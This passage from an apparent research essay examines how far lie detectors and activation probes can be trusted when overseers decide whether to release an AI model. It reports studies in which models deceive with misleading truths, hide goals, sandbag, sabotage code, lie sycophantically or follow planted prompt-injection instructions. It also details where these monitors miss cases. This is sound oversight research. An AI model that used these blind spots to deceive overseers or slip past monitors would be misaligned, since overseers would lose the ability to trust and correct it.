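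Berger tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 97 questions, each with three possible answers: an honest one, a lie and a misleading truth. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading truth was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When Berger told the models to deceive without lying and gave two examples, Gemma chose the misleading truth 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral chose it only 22 times, which is below chance.

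Berger then trained truth probes on 6,217 other statements. Each probe had two versions, one trained on single statements and the other on the same statements presented as answers to questions in a short dialogue. Both versions classified all the answers to the 97 questions.

| Model | Probe trained on | Misleading truths flagged | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Single statements | 54% | 84% | 23% |
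| Llama | Dialogues | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Mistral | Single statements | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 82% | 65% | 19% |
| Gemma | Single statements | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 64% | 80% | 5% |

The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading truths, and for all three models they flagged a significantly smaller share of misleading truths than of lies. Training on dialogues raised detection of misleading truths for every model and reduced false alarms. After this training, the gap in detection between misleading truths and lies remained significant only for Gemma.

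It is odd that a truth probe flags true statements. Berger suggests that the dialogue-trained probes may have picked up a representation of deceptiveness. They could also be reacting to answers that don't fit the question, as in the hippopotamus example, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The probes for Mistral were also weak, with 61–66% accuracy on ordinary true and false statements. The models chose from prepared answers on instruction, and Berger acknowledges that this may be role play or a simple reflex. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a probe would do against a capable model with its own reasons to mislead. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on those percentages. A clean result from a lie detector is much stronger evidence that a model has not lied than that it has not deceived anyone.

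Existing tests do little to measure this gap. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fabrication (producing false content) from omission and from "pragmatic distortion" (misleading with technically true statements). All 50 benchmarks it surveys test fabrication, but only nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. Omission is hard to test because someone has to specify what the model should have said.

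### Turning an omission into a statement

A lie detector can still catch many serious cases if overseers ask the right follow-up questions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a detector of statements the model knows to be false could catch strategic deception. They suggest questioning the model after each evaluation and applying the detector to its replies. Berger quotes their claim to contest it but omits their concession that such a detector would have "a higher false negative rate", so Berger and Smith et al. disagree less than they appear to.

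Lawyers have long had to deal with misleading truths. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but he had also held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Chief Justice Burger wrote that it was up to the questioner to pin the witness down, and that "a single additional question" could have done so.

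Burger also distinguished testimony from fraud. The law punishes fraudsters for misleading people with selected true statements because they choose what to present, whereas lawyers largely control what a witness has to disclose. A model that writes a report on its own safety is closer to the fraudster's position. Checking each sentence for falsehood reveals little about what the model left out, so overseers should also ask it precise questions.

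*Telling FIBS* applies this idea to actions. An AI agent can sabotage code without writing a false sentence, so the researchers added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote the answer "No" for the agent, which gave it no chance to be evasive, and compared the probe's score for that denial with its score for "Yes". Their strongest probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of simulated tasks, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions.

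When overseers depend on the model's own words, they may have to press harder than Burger's remark suggests. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), simulated witnesses resisted a broad question in 97% of 300 scenarios, and a narrower one just as often. Only 37% resisted a final demand for a direct answer, and 94% gave a substantive reply to it. But the designers built these witnesses to yield under specific questioning, and overseers can't assume that a model concealing something will do the same.

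Follow-up questions also require some suspicion of what the model is hiding. In the longer of the two sets of tasks in *Telling FIBS*, general questions produced false alarms, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task", which fit the kind of misbehaviour they had set up. In the hidden-goal tests, they asked each model about specific goals, including the one its training had given it. The lawyer who questioned Bronston could have noticed that the reply didn't answer the question, but a long report may give no sign that a fact is missing.

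### A list of facts for the decision

Overseers can make these gaps visible by listing the facts the release depends on before they run the readout. If they wait until afterwards, they may be tempted to keep only the questions it can answer. A fact is askable if overseers can phrase it as a precise question and have evidence that the model represents the answer in the contexts where people will use the model. An askable fact is answered if the readout also gives a sufficiently confident answer in those contexts. All facts that are not answered are open, including askable ones on which the readout abstains.

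For the model in case B, part of the list might look like this.

| Fact the release depends on | Askable? | Answered? | Other evidence if open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not tamper with code during testing | Yes | Yes | |
| It has no hidden goal of favouring one supplier | Yes | No, the readout abstains for enterprise customers | Comparison of its advice to different kinds of customer |
| Its safety report omits no serious failure | Only for failures that overseers can name | No | Logs of the tests, which reviewers read without relying on the report |
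| It will behave as well with more authority as it does now | No, the model may not know | No | Trials with limited permissions and close monitoring |
| It poses no danger missing from this list | No | No | Outside reviewers and limits on how people may use it |

The readout covers one of these five facts, and even a perfectly accurate readout would give overseers no information about the supplier or the missing failures. For each open fact, overseers should state what the other evidence shows and whether it is strong enough for the decision. If they have no such evidence, they can change the decision so it no longer depends on that fact, for example by releasing the model without permission to deploy code.

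## Testing error rates at the threshold that will be used

Overseers need to know a readout's miss rate and false-alarm rate for the facts it covers, measured at the threshold they will use. A readout can have a high AUROC and still perform very poorly at that threshold.

### What AUROC leaves open

AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. An overseer who can accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1% will use only the first hundredth of that curve, but nearly all of the AUROC comes from the rest, where the detector flags between 1% and 100% of honest cases.

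AUROC does limit the errors a detector can make, though only loosely. At any threshold, each missed falsehood scores below each honest statement that the detector wrongly flags, so every such pair is in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the share of all pairs in the wrong order is 1 − AUROC, and therefore

miss rate × false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − AUROC.

The detector that examined 100 statements in the first section missed 4 falsehoods and wrongly flagged 8 honest statements. It scored each of those 4 falsehoods as less suspicious than each of those 8 honest statements, so it misordered at least 32 of the 1,600 pairs of a falsehood and an honest statement, or 2%. Its AUROC can therefore be at most 0.98. But a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could miss every falsehood at a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest statements. In case B, where the readout is allowed to miss at most 1.8% of concealing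 models and flag at most 5% of honest ones, only an AUROC of at least 0.9991 would guarantee those rates. A readout with a lower AUROC might still meet them, but overseers would have to measure its error rates to find out.

Some real detectors have a high AUROC but miss many cases when the threshold is set for a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by AI agents. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

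*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example among detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. A detector called MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and harmful prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 against one family of attacks but caught 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4% of the same family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored just below the first threshold, which barely affects AUROC. When thresholds were set to allow 1% false alarms, none of the activation- or gradient-based detectors in the study caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the twelve families, although average AUROCs went as high as 0.962.

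Two lie detectors can also have the same AUROC but perform very differently once a threshold is set. In *Did you lie?*, two probes each had an AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to lie. With each threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, their balanced accuracy (the average of recall, the share of lies flagged, and the share of honest responses not flagged) was 0.52 and 0.65. If both probes kept to a 1% false-alarm rate on the test questions, they caught about 5% and 31% of the lies, respectively.

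AUROC is still useful for research. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main measure because it studies how well activations separate truthful from deceptive states, which doesn't require a threshold. It acknowledges that deployed lie detectors need strict limits on false alarms and leaves those to future work. That is reasonable for a scientific study, but an overseer can't use the result to decide whether to release a model.

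### Settling the test in advance

Overseers can measure the error rates directly, but they need to fix the target, the unit of decision, the comparison method and the threshold before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose whichever version of the test makes the readout look best, perhaps without noticing.

The target is what counts as a positive case. A probe that recognises risky requests may not recognise lies, even if both sets of results are reported as safety monitoring.

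The unit of decision is whatever a flag acts on, which is an answer in case A and a whole model in case B. Suppose a lie detector checks ten replies in a conversation, and a single flag stops the conversation. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per reply and the errors are independent, the chance of stopping an honest conversation is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that testing single replies, however many, cannot establish the false alarm rate for whole conversations. If a detector flags 5% of honest replies, the rate for ten-reply conversations could be as low as 5%, if the same conversations set it off at every reply, or as high as 50%, if no two false alarms fall in the same conversation. Overseers can solve this by calibrating on conversations, which means recording the highest score in each honest conversation and choosing a threshold that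 only the permitted share of those scores exceeds.

Setting the threshold using the wrong unit can change a headline result considerably. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false-alarm rate. Their method scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but according to *Did you lie?* the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered recall on one of the original datasets from 96% to 73.2%.

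Comparing a readout with a simpler method shows how much the readout adds. Naagarajan and Streif examined benchmarks that ask a method to name the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading anything. Their own activation-based monitor, which predicts whether a run failed, had an AUROC of 0.787, but counting the steps gave 0.716. After they removed the effect of transcript length, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.679, so it was still informative, though less than the first figure suggests.

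The natural comparison for most readouts is a monitor that reads only the visible text, since overseers who can get the same result from text don't need access to activations. They should make this comparison on more than one kind of data. The AUROC of Naagarajan and Streif's text monitor dropped from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer in the agent's conversations, while the AUROC of their activation monitor hardly changed.

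Overseers then set the threshold on calibration cases, which must be separate from both the training and the test cases and should resemble the cases in real use. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on 200 curated prompts so that it would flag 5% of harmless ones. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the model. Calibrating on the same number of real messages gave a lower rate, so the problem was the source of the prompts, rather than their number. A threshold based on real messages brought false alarms back to around 5%, but average detection on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57%, because the earlier detection rate had depended on exceeding the 5% false-alarm target.

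After that, overseers run the frozen readout on the test cases once. If they try several versions on the same cases and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK with 50 different random seeds, which change the reference examples and the sample of attacks. The seeds in the published configuration gave the highest average AUROC of all the runs for three models and the second highest for the fourth. The researchers don't infer anything about how those seeds were chosen. On one model, detection of one attack family ranged from 0% to 100% when only the reference examples were redrawn, so a result from one draw is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

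The test report should give both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, with uncertainty intervals. A low miss rate is uninformative on its own because a detector can achieve it by flagging everything.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a readout makes no errors in m independent trials. If its true error rate were a or higher, the chance of a clean run that long would be at most (1 − a)^m. To claim with confidence 1 − d that the error rate is below a, overseers need this chance to be no more than d:

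(1 − a)^m ≤ d.

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − a), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log d / log(1 − a).

At 95% confidence, d is 0.05, and the required numbers are these:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.8% (case B, starting from a 5% chance of concealment) | about 165 |
| 0.38% (case B, starting from 20%) | about 787 |
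| 0.1% | about 2,995 |

For small error rates, the number of trials needed is close to 3/a, so halving the target error rate roughly doubles it. These numbers are minimums because they assume the readout makes no errors during testing. If the readout missed one concealing model in case B, overseers would need about 262 trials to support the same claim.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If overseers set the threshold at the highest score among m independent honest cases, they can treat those cases as m clean trials. To stay within the staff budget in case A, which allows a false-alarm rate of 0.11%, they would need about 2,700 honest answers. These are not hard to collect, because ordinary use produces many of them.

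A confidence of 95% here means that a readout with a miss rate of 1.8% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that the miss rate is below 1.8% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what overseers believed before the test. Some may find the standard too strict for a single release, where the expected miss rate matters more than its upper limit. An overseer who began by treating every miss rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would expect a miss rate of 1/(m + 2) after m trials without a miss, and 54 such trials would bring that below 1.8%. That starting assumption is debatable, and the test would still require 54 concealing models, which is a lot.

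### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao, at Alibaba Cloud, has carried out the most complete audit of this kind on activation monitors so far among the studies discussed here. It starts from an eight-part "contract" that fixes what a claim about a monitor means. One of the four settings uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent reads tool results that contain planted instructions, and the contract for that setting looks like this:

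| Part | What it fixes | In the AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations may see | The full visible history up to the planted text |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same and must stay on one side of the data split | The user's task |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | At the agent's first request after the planted text |
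| Unit | What an alarm is charged to | A case, made up of ten attempts at the same task |
| Comparator | The method to beat | Text features, tool information and forecasts by a larger model |
| Calibration | How the threshold is set | From the highest safe-attempt score in each separate calibration case |
| Cost | What alarms and monitoring cost | False alarms and hits counted, cost of intervening not measured |

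Gao then distinguishes three levels of claim. "Representation accessibility" requires only that a probe ranks new cases well, which shows that the information is present in the activations in a usable form. "Restricted predictive value" requires that activations improve on a competent monitor with access to the same visible information at the same moment. The value is restricted because the text a model has read fully determines its activations, so a good enough reader of that text could in principle do as well. "Alarm-policy validity" requires that a threshold fixed in advance keeps false alarms within budget and catches enough positive cases, in a test with enough cases to show both.

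None of the four settings reached the highest level. The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with visible text. The budgets are the false-alarm rates Gao targeted when setting the thresholds.

| Setting | The monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 10% budget | Highest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | Restricted predictive value |
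| LASR | Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | Restricted predictive value |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow a planted instruction | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | Representation accessibility |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

The starkest result comes from a secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averages activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold for a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at 10% it caught four. Part of this contrast arises because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while each case is a group of ten. When Gao scored whole cases, the main activation monitor's AUROC was only 0.803. Even so, the secondary monitor's recall at the 5% budget was poor, with a 95% interval that reaches only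 about 9%.

The AgentDojo thresholds also produced more false alarms than intended. At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 safe attempts, or 18.7%, with an interval of 10.6% to 29.3%. Gao calculates that 14 or more would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so the two sets probably came from different distributions.

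Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases without a failure for ST-WebAgentBench. The zero-failure bound requires 29 for a false-alarm limit of 10% and 59 for 5%, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly records the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as an abstention, not a success. The data contained 2,237 moments at which the monitor could have been read, but these came from a small number of task templates and could not make up for the missing independent cases.

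The choice of unit also mattered on AgentDojo. When Gao regrouped the scores so that each case had one attempt, the text-only monitor's recall at the 5% budget was 36%, compared with 5% for ten attempts. The comparison is rough because the smaller groups also left fewer cases to test, but it suggests that overseers who expect an agent to make one attempt can't take their error rate from a test that allowed ten.

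A further experiment shows that a monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse in use. In the LASR setting, Gao trained a version of the monitor to rank well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit, recall rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit failed, so the result is a counterexample rather than grounds for recommending the method.

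The audit is limited evidence about readouts. It has a single author, and its monitors predict inputs and behaviour, not what a model believes. The Models Under Pressure and LASR analyses are retrospective, since earlier results on those benchmarks were already known. The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. Gao also chose the required recall of 80%, and another overseer might accept less.

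Some of the results are better than the verdicts suggest. At the 5% budget, adding activations raised recall from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR, and the intervals for both gains exclude zero. The first gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, because the text monitor there used only word features, while the one for LASR also had forecasts from a larger model. The threshold for Models Under Pressure was also much stricter than intended. With 69 calibration cases, Gao had to set it at the highest score among them, and the combined monitor then flagged only 0.7% of harmless test inputs. More calibration cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall.

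### Independent cases are models, not prompts

In case B, each trial puts one concealing model through the overseers' whole procedure, so asking that model more questions does not add a trial.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show the difference between testing many replies and testing many models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They wanted an automated auditor to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Each classifier provides only one example of such a gap, so they trained 1,650 small classifiers. For lie detection, where the auditor judges one reply at a time, they used four language models and up to 3,000 queries for each. This data can support an error rate for replies from those four models, but it offers almost no information about how often another model would escape detection altogether.

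Suppose overseers test their readout on five concealing models, ask each 1,000 questions, and catch all five. The 5,000 replies count as only five trials. At 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound rules out only miss rates above 45%, which is useless for case B.

Nobody has 165 suitable models. *Did you lie?* lists at least 80 open-weight model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait), 56 of them from a single collection called AuditBench. The researchers think none of these has strong enough evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Some may have learned to give a false answer as a reflex, in which case a lie detector would be right not to flag them. The researchers also trained 13 organisms themselves, and those models' written reasoning gives better evidence of what they believe. If a readout caught all 13 and they counted as independent,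 its miss rate could still be as high as 21%. But the 13 cover only seven hidden behaviours in two closely related base models, and if a readout caught seven out of seven, its miss rate could be as high as 35%.

AuditBench has the same problem. Its 56 models have only 14 different hidden behaviours, each instilled in four ways. A perfect score would rule out a miss rate above 5% if all 56 models were independent, and above 19% if only the 14 behaviours were. The actual limit is probably between the two, but it might be above 19% if the shared base model makes all the models easy to catch for the same reason.

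Producing more models is feasible. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 682 versions of existing language models, each with a known behaviour, and used them to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned.

Many of those behaviours are harmless, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. A model used to build a readout also can't serve as an independent test of it. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to AuditBench, it produced at least one correct description of the hidden behaviour for 50 of the 56 models. The six misses are a rate of 11%, with an interval of roughly 4% to 22% even if every model counts as independent. That is good by the standards of the field but still well above 1.8%. It also doesn't measure false alarms. In a separate test, the add-on claimed deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from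 two models that did underperform, and in about 16% of responses from models that didn't.

Overseers with enough computing power could train several hundred models to conceal something, varying the base model, the hidden behaviour and the training method as much as possible. They could then report the miss rate by model, with separate figures for each family. Applying the zero-failure bound would still require assuming that these models and the real concealing ones come from the same population, and nobody can randomly sample models that have learned on their own to conceal something.

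## Why high accuracy on ordinary datasets does not bound rare failures

Researchers can test a readout only on the cases they can collect. The readout can get almost all of those right and still fail every time on a kind of case that determines whether a release is safe.

### How a good average hides a small group

Suppose overseers test a truth probe on 10,000 statements. Half are false, and ten of the false ones concern the model's own plans. If the probe classifies those ten as true and everything else correctly, its accuracy is 99.9%, even though it missed every false statement about the model's plans. The failure has little effect on AUROC either. Even if the probe scores those ten statements as more truthful than every true statement, only 0.2% of true-false pairs are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.998.

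A probe that makes ten errors about geography has the same accuracy as one that makes ten errors about plans on the same dataset, but it is much more useful to an overseer worried about plans. Overseers can tell the two probes apart by measuring a separate error rate for each kind of statement, but to do this they need to know which kinds matter and collect enough examples of each. Ten examples are too few to establish a low error rate, even if the probe gets them all right.

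### When rare cases become common

The mix of cases in use will often differ from the mix in the test. For each kind of case, let p be its share of the test, q its share in use, and e the readout's error rate on it. If e stays the same, then

error in use = Σ q × e = Σ (q/p) × p × e ≤ R × error in the test,

where Σ means adding up over all kinds of case, and R is the largest value of q/p. In other words, R is the largest ratio by which any kind of case becomes more common. In the example, statements about plans make up 0.1% of the test. If they make up 10% of the statements in use, R is 100 and the error rate rises from 0.1% to 10%. The error reaches the bound because all of the probe's mistakes are on the kind of statement whose share grew most. A probe with the same error rate on every kind of statement would do no worse than before.

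In case B, the readout may miss at most 1.8% of concealing models. If some method of concealment could be 100 times as common among real concealing models as among those in the test, this bound means that overseers would need a test miss rate of at most 0.018% to be sure of meeting that limit. Demonstrating such a rate would require testing more than 16,000 concealing models. If the test contains no examples of a method, p is zero, and the result puts no limit on how often the readout misses that method.

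The effect of a new mix of inputs depends on how unevenly a readout's errors are spread across them. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) found that even mild changes can significantly worsen the performance of truth probes on medical questions. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, plain language for patients, clinical shorthand and casual internet writing. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also trained separate probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others.

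| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | about 0.03 |
| Writing style | about 0.10 |
| Source of questions, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source of questions, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The figure for writing style may slightly overstate the probe's reliability, because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer for each style. When they changed the source of the questions, they fixed the layer beforehand. The largest fall came from moving to MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and differences in question format did not explain it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the signal depends partly on how a dataset is put together, as well as on medical knowledge. All of these were ordinary exam questions that nobody had designed to fool a probe. An overseer who had tested only on held-out MedQA questions would have had no warning of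 the fall.

### Searching until something passes

Overseers can make rare errors common themselves if they use a readout to choose between options. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 designs for a safety-critical component, and the readout has a 0.1% chance of passing a bad one. If all the designs are bad and the readout's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

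Any design the overseers then accept is bad, even though the readout was right about 99.9% of the designs on average. Even if one of the 1,000 designs is good and the readout has a 95% chance of passing it, overseers who pick at random from the designs that pass have about a 38% chance of picking a bad one.

As with false alarms over a whole conversation, the 63% figure holds only if the errors are independent. At the same average error rate, the chance of at least one error in a batch could be as low as 0.1%, if the readout errs on either every design or none, or as high as 100%, if it never errs more than once per batch.

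A release decision can involve the same kind of search. In case B, suppose a developer retrains the model each time the readout flags it, but every new version still conceals something. If the readout has an independent 1.8% chance of missing each version, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets past the readout is about 30%. Repeated retraining could raise that chance further, because training against a readout can strengthen whatever it misses.

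### When truth coincides with something else

If truth and some other feature agree on every training example, a probe can learn either one, a problem called aliasing. Testing the probe on more examples of the same kind won't show which it has learned.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of that form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they scored true statements as less truthful than false ones. A probe would produce these results if it detected whether the city is in the country, because that matches the truth of every affirmative statement but is the opposite for every negated one.

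Probes from the middle layers worked well on both affirmative and negated statements. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, and a direction that tracks truth with or without negation accounted for about 10%. In the middle layers, the more general direction dominated. Probes from the early layers scored just as well on affirmative statements, so an overseer who tested only those statements would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

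Truth can also coincide with the answer a model is supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this with a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | True bit | Answer the model should give |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

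In ally conversations, the true bit and the prescribed answer have the same labels, so training a probe for either one produces the same probe. In rival conversations the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them.

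The labels alone don't determine which feature a probe will follow. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally conversations had AUROCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. In an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. The probe that scored 0.080 was trained on ally conversations with the same system prompt as the test, while the one that scored 0.986 was trained on conversations with a different prompt.

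The study covers a single artificial game, and its main comparison favours the probes trained on both kinds of conversation because they had about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the bit, so those probes may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation could still reach 1.000 in later layers, but none of the models in that version deceived rivals reliably. In practice, training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of deception, and Jayabahu points out that overseers may have none for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving.

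Readouts that use only text can have the same flaw. EleutherAI, a research group, describes an experiment with trivia questions in its 2026 account of a lie-detection contest it took part in. The team chose 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know the answer. The reply was false for the first 60 questions. Three other language models acting as judges could partly tell which replies were false, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies were identical.

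The judges seem to have relied on their own knowledge. EleutherAI could predict the false denials with an AUROC of about 0.82 from whether one judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question. Once EleutherAI compared only questions that were alike in whether the judge knew the answer, the remaining difference was no better than chance. This method works as long as the judge and the model know roughly the same things. Overseers most need a readout when a much stronger model falsely denies knowing something the judge doesn't know, but the judge would probably accept that denial.

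### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Aliasing would explain why many lie detectors work well on familiar lies but poorly on new ones. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors transfer to new kinds of lies, using about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a model playing a public relations representative denied a fact that it stated correctly when asked neutrally. In another, a model chose a bad chess move after the prompt warned that a high rating would lead to its shutdown. In a third, a star marked a wrong answer, and the model picked that answer and justified it without mentioning the star.

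The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. These detectors answered a question about the transcript rather than reading activations with a probe. The researchers trained each one on half the types of lie and tested it on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and truthful answers. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning.

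Most of the improvement from adding data of the same sort came within the first 400 examples, and combining datasets did not improve performance on new types of lie. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike. One trained on false claims of inability also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting rather than a general sign of deception.

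Some of the shortfall may have other causes. A model that follows a star may have no internal access to the reason for its choice, in which case it can't report that its explanation is false. The labels were also uncertain, and a review by GPT-5 changed about 25% of them. Larger models sometimes needed no special training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked about lies without fine-tuning, which left little room to measure any improvement from it.

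Probes on activations can also score well on ordinary datasets and fail on other cases. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. The researchers then tested for sycophantic lies by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. On these lies, probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5.

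In "expectation-inverted" lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and is labeled a lie in the dataset. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. One would expect the probe to get ordinary statements the wrong way round, because it was trained to classify true statements as lies. Those labels are wrong for a detector of knowing falsehoods, so the failure on sycophantic lies is better evidence of a problem with transfer.

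A probe trained on all of these domains together performed well on every one. The activations therefore contained a signal that worked across domains, which training on a single domain had missed. Ying and colleagues also found that a measure of similarity between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's domain. But an overseer can't use this measure to check transfer to an unknown kind of lie, because the measure requires a probe already trained on that kind.

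Further training of the model can also change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. Overseers would therefore need to repeat their transfer tests after changing a model, even if the questions stayed the same.

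EleutherAI had a similar experience in the contest. The team trained more than ten versions of a linear probe, and versions that did well on the development data often did no better than chance on new data. The team later tested five of the probes on datasets covering a range of behaviors, including factual lies, secret-keeping, deliberate underperformance and hidden traits. Every probe did very well on some datasets, but each also ranked lies as more honest than honest answers on at least one other, by a statistically significant margin.

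The contest's standard text-based judge was also uneven, with an AUROC of 0.95–0.97 on one validation dataset and 0.53–0.61 on the other, depending on the model. After a month of improvements, EleutherAI's own text-based method reached 0.86–0.92 on the harder dataset. Researchers can often fix a failure like this once a score reveals it, but they have no score for a kind of lie nobody has tested.

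### Evidence that broader training helps

The strongest evidence of transfer comes from *Telling FIBS*. Its training dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. In most of them, a reader can tell from the conversation or common knowledge whether the final statement is false. *Telling FIBS* then tests whether probes trained on these examples can detect falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

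The dataset's design removes some obvious sources of aliasing. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no answer. "Yes" is honest if the earlier reply was accurate and a lie if it wasn't, and the reverse holds for "No". The dataset includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a false first reply or the word "Yes". The researchers also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

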